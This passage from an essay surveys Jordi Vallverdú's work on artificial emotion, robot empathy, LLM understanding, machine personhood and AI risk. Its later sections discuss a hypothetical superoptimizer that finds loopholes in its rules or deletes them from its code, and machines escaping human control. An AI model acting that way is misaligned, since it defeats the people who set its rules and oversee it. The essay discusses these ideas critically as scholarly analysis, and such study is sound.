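| Disgust | high | low | low |
| Surprise | high | low | high |
| Enjoyment or joy | high | high | low |
| Interest or excitement | high | high | high |

Vallverdú and his co-authors then linked the three chemicals to five properties of an ordinary computer system:

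- **Computing utilisation** is how busy the processors are on average. Dopamine and serotonin raise it.
- **Computing distribution** is how unevenly the processors share the work, measured by the variance. Noradrenaline concentrates the work on the current activity.
- **Memory distribution** is how unevenly the system divides its working memory among the processors. It also depends on noradrenaline.
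- **Storage volume** is the amount of data the system uses, which stands for long-term memory. Dopamine raises it, and so does serotonin in one of the two accounts they give.
- **Storage bandwidth** is the number of connections between processors and stores of data. Serotonin raises it.

The first two properties can vary separately. Four processors each running at 30% of capacity have the same average load as one at 90% and three at 10%, but the variance is zero in the first case and 1,200 in the second. High noradrenaline should produce a concentrated load like the second.

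Fear combines low serotonin, high dopamine and low noradrenaline. Low noradrenaline makes a frightened machine spread its work and memory widely instead of concentrating on the threat. Low serotonin leaves it with few connections. High dopamine makes the processors busier and increases storage, so the machine should remember the episode well, but low serotonin reduces processor use and perhaps storage. The design has no equation for combining the two effects, so it does not determine whether a frightened machine works harder than a calm one.

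The low noradrenaline is also hard to reconcile with fear's effects. Fear tends to narrow attention, and Vallverdú and colleagues themselves quote Lövheim on the link between noradrenaline and the fight-or-flight response. NEUCOGAR inherits this problem from Lövheim's cube, which was a hypothesis.

Their experiment covered only the dopamine axis. They used NEST, a program that simulates networks of spiking neurons, to model a circuit that helps control movement. Signals from the cortex pass through the striatum and then along one of two routes. The direct route reduces inhibition of the thalamus, which then excites the cortex, while the indirect route increases that inhibition. Dopamine strengthens the direct route relative to the indirect one.

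The team simulated one second of activity, with dopamine released at 400 milliseconds. Neurons in the thalamus and motor cortex then fired more until about 550 milliseconds. The team interpreted the extra firing as higher computing utilisation and the stronger connections that followed as more storage, and concluded that the model was sound on this axis.

That conclusion is too strong. They had built a circuit in which dopamine favours the excitatory route, so more firing was largely to be expected. They present the test as one of fear, but anger, joy and interest also have high dopamine, so a burst of dopamine alone does not distinguish fear from the other three. The simulated brain faced no threat and had no decision to make. The experiment measured the firing of model neurons and did not show a computer redistributing its own work or memory in response to an emotion.

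The rest of NEUCOGAR was a proposal. Adding serotonin would let the team test joy, fear, disgust and humiliation, the four emotions with low noradrenaline. Testing all eight emotions would also require adding noradrenaline.

Talanov and Vallverdú's later work moved towards connecting simulated neurons with real bodies. In *Neuropunk Revolution*, Talanov, Vallverdú and colleagues (2022) require such a system to compute each nerve impulse within about a millisecond, the period during which a real neuron cannot fire again. This limit forces a compromise, because more realistic neuron models need more computing power. One simplified model could run thousands of neurons in real time, but with little biological realism.

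Talanov and Vallverdú's 2025 synthetic hippocampus deals with long-term memory, which NEUCOGAR had barely addressed because it treated such memory as a quantity of data. In animals, the hippocampus helps link an event to the place where it happened. A rat needs that link to fear the corner where it once received a shock.

### Blended cognition

NEUCOGAR was also meant to explain how a mind switches between ways of reasoning. Vallverdú and his co-authors suggested that artificial neuromodulators could influence which rule a system follows at a given moment. He developed the theme in *Blended Cognition*, his 2019 volume with Müller. Blended cognition is the human habit of combining different heuristics, or rules of thumb, in a single task.

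Someone choosing a way home at night might estimate the travel time, follow most of her usual route, and avoid one street because something there once frightened her. The volume treats such mixed reasoning, which a logician might call inconsistent, as a source of human adaptability and creativity, and as a model for robots. The difficulty for an engineer is deciding when the robot should switch strategies. Vallverdú proposes that emotion could control the switching, but the dopamine experiment did not involve any choice between strategies.

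### How people respond to robots

People respond emotionally to robots regardless of the robots' internal workings. In *Fake Empathy and HRI* (2018), Vallverdú and Nishida's group tested whether this response depends on what people believe about the robot. Seventeen participants interacted with a robot controlled by a hidden person (a "Wizard of Oz" experiment). They met the same robot each time but believed they were meeting up to three different ones, some described as more humanlike than others. The researchers used questionnaires and video from several angles to look for signs of empathy.

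The results favoured their hypothesis that people show more empathy towards a robot they believe to be more humanlike. Using one robot ruled out differences in appearance as an explanation. But the study had only seventeen participants, and some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. The team called it preliminary and recommended a larger study.

The robot's body matters too. An affordance is a feature that makes some actions possible and limits others, as a hammer's shape suggests how to hold it. Vallverdú and Trovato extend the idea to emotional affordances, which are cues that invite an emotional response. In *New Friends 4.0, emotional affordances for human-robot interaction* (UABDivulga, 2017), Vallverdú writes that we would not accept a mocking smile from a friend when we talk about our worries, and he expects us to judge a robot's expression the same way.

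Vallverdú and Trovato hoped that laboratories could use their model to build libraries of emotional cues for robots. That would be difficult because a library would have to record the situation as well as the expression. The friend's smile, for example, would be welcome a minute later, after a joke. The library would also have to record the culture, which Vallverdú includes among the variables. He put less emphasis on culture in 2010, when he and Casacuberta relied on Paul Ekman's research to argue that people everywhere express basic emotions with the same facial expressions.

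### Empathy in medical machines

In a 2014 chapter on medical machines, Vallverdú and Casacuberta argued that empathy is the key emotion in health care. They asked how telemedicine, care robots and mobile apps could recognise patients' emotions and respond with suitable ones of their own. They also discussed the risks to privacy and who is responsible when a machine makes a mistake. They had already raised the privacy concern in 2010, when they predicted that many people would recoil from a machine that records their feelings.

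Another objection is that the empathy is false. Damiano and Dumouchel (2020), in *Emotions in Relation*, associate this view above all with Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology. She argues that a robot cannot return a person's affection, so the relationship rests on an illusion. Vulnerable people would be the easiest to manipulate, and families might leave their care to machines.

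Casacuberta and Vallverdú's 2010 position suggests the reply that if the purpose is practical, it does not matter whether the machine feels anything. This is reasonable for a tutoring program, which succeeds if the pupil learns. It is less convincing when a patient confides in a machine because she thinks it cares about her. She may feel better, but the design has encouraged her false belief.

Damiano and Dumouchel offer a different defence, arguing that rejecting all social robots would rule out useful ones, such as those that help children with special needs practise social skills. It would also leave engineers with no guidance on making the others safer. They add that if every exchange with a robot is unreal, violence against one is unreal too, and critics would then have no grounds for objecting to robots that invite abuse. They want ethicists to work with designers and judge each robot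 by its effects on people.

This is a good case against a general ban, but the patient still has a false belief. Her doctors could tell her what the machine is. That might have a drawback, because people's responses in the fake-empathy study seemed to depend on how the researchers had described the robot.

### Coordination instead of inner feeling

Damiano and Dumouchel's defence rests on a larger disagreement about what an emotion is. In Vallverdú's programs, an emotion is a signal or a chemical level inside the machine. Damiano and Dumouchel think roboticists should stop asking whether a robot has emotions and ask whether it can coordinate affectively with people.

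They use "affective coordination" to mean a mostly unconscious exchange of expressions through which two parties shape each other's intentions. Two people must want to deal with each other before they can cooperate, and a glance or a tone of voice helps settle whether they do. An emotion is a moment that stands out in the exchange, such as a sudden reversal. A person has an emotion only in relation to others, just as John can be taller than Louise but cannot be "taller than" on his own.

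This approach gives researchers something they can test. Paro, a robot seal, has nothing like an animal's emotional system, so it would fail a test of whether it has emotions. Experimenters can still observe whether a person and Paro adjust to each other, and the result may vary by robot or setting. Emotional affordances fit this approach well because they depend on the robot, the person and the situation together. NEUCOGAR fits it badly because its experiment had no second party.

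The weak point is how much the robot contributes. Damiano and Dumouchel define coordination as reciprocal, but they say robots change their users' readiness to act and only "sometimes" their own. When only the person changes, the exchange looks more like a response to a film than like coordination. Building a machine that feels pain was among Vallverdú's original aims, and successful coordination would not show whether he had done so.

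## Machine understanding, moral status and the dangers of AI

Vallverdú has long defended embodied cognition, the view that thinking depends on the body that does it. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text to predict and produce language, pose a problem for this view because they write fluently about pain and hunger without a body that could feel either. In 2025 he argued that LLMs can understand something despite lacking a body. His views on what machines might feel, what rights they might have and what harm they might do are older, and they are not all consistent.

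### Understanding without a body

Vallverdú and Redondo (2025), in *Disembodied Meaning*, credit LLMs with an "operational understanding" that rivals some aspects of human cognition. They start from a coherence-based theory, which holds that meaning depends on how expressions relate to one another. Under this theory, a system knows much of what "fever" means if it correctly connects the word with infection, thermometers and aspirin. Their evidence includes LLMs' performance in medical licensing exams, multilingual communication and policymaking.

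They set this against two familiar arguments. The symbol grounding problem is that symbols defined only by other symbols never connect with the world, just as someone who knows no Chinese could search a Chinese–Chinese dictionary forever without learning what any word stands for. In John Searle's Chinese Room, a person answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding the questions.

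Vallverdú took a different view in his conversation with Levin, apparently recorded in 2025, where he doubted that LLMs are disembodied at all. He called them "second-hand approaches to human cognition", because millions of people with bodies wrote the text that LLMs learn from, and their ways of reasoning are built into it. A system that learns to continue the text picks up some of that reasoning. (The quotation comes from a machine-made transcript that contains errors.)

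Vallverdú and Redondo describe LLMs as disembodied but effective, which suggests that meaning does not require a body. This conflicts with the view in the conversation that meaning requires a body, even if a borrowed one. Exam results cannot show which view is right, because LLMs would be expected to do well under either.

Either way, he has to answer the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, M ⊆ E × I. Each pair (e, i) joins something a person says to what she wants to achieve by saying it. That intent usually concerns the world outside language, and a system trained only on text gets the expressions without the intents. Millière and Buckner, in *How AI Learns Words but Not Meaning*, likewise separate learning a language's syntax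 from understanding it.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with a thought experiment about a clever octopus. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. The octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and replies in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but then the other person writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it can't give her any useful advice.

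Vallverdú's point about embodied authors does not answer this, because embodied people also wrote the messages on the cable. The amount of text matters more. An LLM has learned from many accounts of bears and sticks and can give usable advice, so the octopus had trouble partly because it had seen too little text.

But more text does not remove the whole difficulty. Suppose someone swapped the directions "left" and "right" in every book in a library. Most people in the books would write with their left hands, and the British would drive on the right. A model trained on the altered library would be as coherent as one trained on the original, but a robot that followed its instructions would turn the wrong way. Coherence alone cannot show which library matches the world, but camera images or physical contact with objects could. Bender and Koller's argument therefore has less force against systems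 that also learn from images or acting.

Others accept Vallverdú's premise but disagree about what follows from it. Durt (2025) also holds that the patterns in human language are intertwined with how people make sense of things, and uses this to explain why LLMs perform so well without context. Yet he had earlier co-written *Against AI Understanding and Sentience* with Froese and Fuchs. Structure inherited from human language could explain an LLM's good answers without any understanding in the machine, just as a recording can preserve a pianist's phrasing without understanding the music.

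In *Understanding AI*, Lyre (2024) treats grounding as a matter of degree with functional, social and causal dimensions. He finds basic evidence of all three in LLMs and concludes that they understand language in an elementary sense. This graded view suits "operational understanding" better than a yes-or-no test does. Defays (2026) describes researchers as still divided over whether LLMs have a new form of understanding or only match patterns without meaning.

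Levin suggested to Vallverdú that human knowledge passes into an LLM much as a caterpillar's memories can pass to the butterfly or moth it becomes. The adult flies and drinks nectar, so a memory about crawling towards leaves is useless until the animal reinterprets it. Information can survive a change of body, but the butterfly's needs give the old memory a new use, and an LLM has no obvious equivalent of those needs.

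If LLMs inherit human habits of thought, they mostly inherit common ones. Vallverdú has therefore suggested, but not yet developed, "neurodiverse" AI that would distribute its attention differently from most people and might find different information in the same data.

### Feeling and death

Vallverdú has asked for years whether a machine could feel. His CV lists a 2011 poster on "programming qualia", the felt qualities of experience, and a 2014 lecture on whether machines can feel. He gave his plainest answer in an interview that Ara published in April 2021, based on a public conversation in Barcelona. Machines feel nothing today, he said, and a robot's cry of "ouch" when someone touches it is theatre. But he thought they would feel if engineers made them complex enough, with enough sensors, though their emotions would differ from ours unless their bodies were exactly like ours.

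The claim about sensors is weak. An airliner has thousands of them and reacts to what they detect, yet nobody thinks it suffers. Sensors give a machine more to react to, but Vallverdú does not explain how reacting becomes feeling. His work on NEUCOGAR, the design based on brain chemicals, did not explain it either.

In 2025 he told Levin that any informational system "fills the world in a specific way", according to the transcript, though he probably said "feels". He thinks a body's physical design determines what counts as information for it, and so how it feels reality. If he did mean every informational system, this claim is far stronger than the one he made in 2021. Thermostats process information, so they would feel, as would the robots he had said felt nothing.

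He also thinks mortality matters. He and Talanov had written about life and death in artificial creatures in 2016, and he told Levin that death gives human life meaning because people organise their activities around it. If this account is to apply to machines, it must add that a deadline can give a life meaning only if somebody cares about what comes before or after it. A chess program divides the limited time on its clock sensibly among its moves, but running out means nothing to it.

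### Non-human persons

In the same 2021 interview, Vallverdú said he was sure that some robots would be "non-human persons", though perhaps not within the lifetime of his audience. When the interviewer asked whether the phrase contradicted itself, he replied that it was not a contradiction in law and gave two precedents.

In 2015 the judge Elena Liberatori recognised Sandra, an orangutan at the Buenos Aires zoo, as a non-human person with some rights. In 2017 Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot made by Hanson Robotics.

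Both events happened, but neither gives him much support. Liberatori treated Sandra as a sentient being, and Vallverdú himself says robots are not sentient. Saudi Arabia announced Sophia's citizenship at an investment conference, without a court case, and Sophia remained a company's product. The announcement shows that a government can call a robot a citizen without much consequence for anyone.

He added that if he could leave everything to his dogs, he could leave it to his robot, and that Japan has cemeteries for robots. In most legal systems, however, a dog cannot own property, so the owner leaves the money to a person or a trust with a duty to look after the dog. A similar arrangement could pay for a robot's repairs without making the robot a legal person. The cemeteries are evidence of how attached people become to their machines.

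The computer scientist Joanna Bryson is a prominent opponent of robot personhood. In a 2010 chapter, *Robots Should Be Slaves*, she argued that robots are possessions whose goals and behaviour people choose. A manufacturer can decide not to build a machine that fears being switched off, and she thinks we should avoid building one if we would owe it anything. In 2017 she and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant added the practical objection that if robots were legally responsible for the harm they caused, their makers and owners could use them to avoid liability, and courts would have no good way to punish a robot.

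One of Vallverdú's own examples supports her case. The interviewer asked what an owner should do with a robot that no longer wants to sweep because it is tired. Vallverdú wondered what would happen once robots had personalities, and gave the example of sex robots. The anthropologist Kathleen Richardson objects that they create a new sexual slavery, he said, while the engineer Sergi Santos replies that his robot need not always agree. Vallverdú then asked who would pay 15,000 euros for a robot with a headache. A refusal programmed by the robot's maker does not by itself show that the robot has wishes anyone must respect.

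Bryson's argument is weaker if machines could come to feel without anyone intending it, as Vallverdú expects to happen when they grow more complex. Her advice not to build such machines would then come too late for those that already existed. Even so, the law could forbid cruelty to them without making them persons, as it does for most animals. Vallverdú's prediction that robots will become legal persons may still come true for practical reasons. Companies are legal persons because this makes it easier to sign contracts and settle debts, and a legislature could extend the status to robots on the same grounds, whether or not they felt anything.

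### Whose values?

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) consider what to do about a technological singularity, a hypothetical point after which machines improve themselves beyond human understanding or control. They call the resulting machine a "superoptimizer" because it would be extremely good at achieving its goals, whatever they were, and would not necessarily be wise or kind.

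They compare it to a genie that enforces any moral theory with enormous power and complete literalness. Simple instructions could go badly wrong:

- **Maximise pleasure:** it might fill the universe with tiny digital minds that repeat one pleasant experience for ever.
- **Minimise human suffering:** it might painlessly kill everyone.
- **Satisfy human desires:** it might rewire people to want nothing except to lie on the ground.
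- **Follow these rules:** it might find loopholes or delete the rules from its code.

People can't easily supply a better instruction, because they don't know their own values well. In one experiment, researchers asked men which of two women's faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice and explained why they had preferred the face they had rejected. Muehlhauser and Helm therefore suggest "value extrapolation", in which the machine would pursue what people would want if they knew more and had reflected on their desires, rather than what they want now.

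*Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues, includes a one-page reply by Vallverdú to one of its chapters. He found the singularity "very plausible" and liked the word "superoptimizer" because it avoids treating machines as human, but he rejected all of the chapter's ideas about ethics.

He objected that ethics has no universal foundation. In his view, every community has its own codes, which rest on starting points that reason cannot settle. People could compile a minimal set of shared rules or invent a new artificial ethics, but they could never discover "true values". This objection only partly applies to Muehlhauser and Helm. They expressly set aside whether morality has a basis in nature, and extrapolating values means working out what people would want, which need not be a moral truth. The objection applies more strongly to their hope that reflection would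 bring different people's values closer together. They admit they do not know how far values would converge or whose values to use, and if Vallverdú is right, a machine might have no single result to act on.

Vallverdú also argued that Muehlhauser and Helm had ignored the body. He holds that a creature's body limits what it can feel and want, and he considers emotion a basic part of any rational being. Superoptimizers with different bodies and minds would therefore have their own ethics. But a body can limit what a machine does without determining its goal. Two identical robot arms can run different programs, one to assemble wheelchairs and the other landmines. Muehlhauser and Helm also deny that a superoptimizer would need to be sentient.

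If Vallverdú were right about bodies, the danger would be greater than they thought, because human values might not survive in a machine built so differently from us. He did not draw that conclusion or propose a way to control such a machine. He returned to the subject in "The Emotional Nature of Postcognitive Singularities", a chapter in *The Technological Singularity* (2017), edited by Callaghan, Miller and colleagues.

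By 2021 he was applying his point about conflicting codes to machines that learn from people. His example, given to Ara, was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide 100 euros and both get nothing if the other refuses. He said Western players never accept an offer far from an even split (in fact, some do), while people in some parts of Asia, Africa and South America accept one euro, because one is more than zero. A machine that learned from both groups might settle on a minimum of 20 euros, which the first group would find humiliating and the second wasteful.

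His other examples were a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter and was making racist comments within 24 hours, and an MIT survey in which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should save. Their answers varied by country. He noted that even judges disagree about the same law. Vallverdú (2021) wrote elsewhere that designers of machines with emotional features make many errors and unfounded assumptions, and that it is vital to control how emotions enter these machines.

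A machine that learns from people need not copy everyone equally, because engineers select its data and correct its results. The conflict is then over who instructs the engineers. When asked how many people would have to agree, Vallverdú answered, "The whole society." He had reached a similar conclusion in his thesis on saccharin, but in both cases he gave no procedure for dealing with people who still disagree.

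### Wonders and barbarities

Vallverdú's darkest predictions concern what machines will learn from people. In 2021 he told Ara that intelligent military robots capable of killing people would certainly exist, and that they would eventually find more creative ways to do it. He mentioned an unarmed American naval vessel that, by his account, had passed through the Panama Canal on its own. He also recalled Mauthausen, the Nazi concentration camp where people had already industrialised killing without robots, and where the crematorium oven still bears its manufacturer's logo.

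"We will transfer Abu Ghraib and Beethoven to robots," Vallverdú said, referring to the Iraqi prison where American soldiers tortured detainees. He said that robots that learn from people without proper control could do "great wonders and great barbarities". When most of the audience said they were leaving more worried than happy, he replied that humans are the problem with robots.

Muehlhauser and Helm describe a different danger. Vallverdú's robots do harm because they imitate or obey cruel people, whereas a superoptimizer with a badly chosen goal and enough power could turn a city into paperclips without anyone being cruel. Better human behaviour would reduce the danger Vallverdú describes, but kind engineers could still give a superoptimizer a bad goal.

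In 2025 he gave Levin a more hopeful picture of a very powerful machine. He said that in every cosmological model all information is eventually destroyed, which makes the universe "a huge cage". In his view, a vast intelligence that wanted to understand everything would have to think about that end, as people think about death. He suggested that it might find people strange and keep them close to learn how they feel reality, rather than kill them as a menace, as people fear.

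His theory of embodiment gives this some support. If feeling depends on having a particular body, a machine with a different one could not learn what human life feels like by examining itself. People would then be a source of information it could not easily replace, so a curious machine would have a reason not to destroy them.

A critic would first ask why the machine should be curious about us. In the volume edited by Eden and colleagues, Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox warn against anthropomorphic bias, the habit of expecting other minds to resemble ours. They argue that human-like minds are a tiny part of the range of possible minds. A machine might gather knowledge only when it helped with some other goal. Vallverdú's 2012 reply supports this objection, because a machine with its own ethics need not share a philosopher's fascination with feeling.

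A machine's curiosity would also be poor protection for people. Biologists are curious about mice, and they breed, cage and dissect them. A machine could study a few hundred people and have no use for the other eight billion, or lose interest once it had learned enough. Vallverdú said "perhaps", and the idea is best taken as a hope. It gives no reason to expect that a machine beyond human control would treat people well.

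His worry about companies concerns the present. In the same conversation he called generative AI the first scientific revolution to happen inside private companies, and contrasted it with nineteenth-century chemistry, when firms such as BASF worked closely with German universities. Calling it the first is an exaggeration, since researchers at Bell Labs, part of the American telephone company AT&T, invented the transistor. But he is right that access is a problem. Companies keep many models closed, and he complained that even the supposedly open ones are not fully open and that the most complex need expensive machines to run. University philosophers can download a small model and examine how it works, but to study the largest ones they usually have to rely on what the owners let them see.
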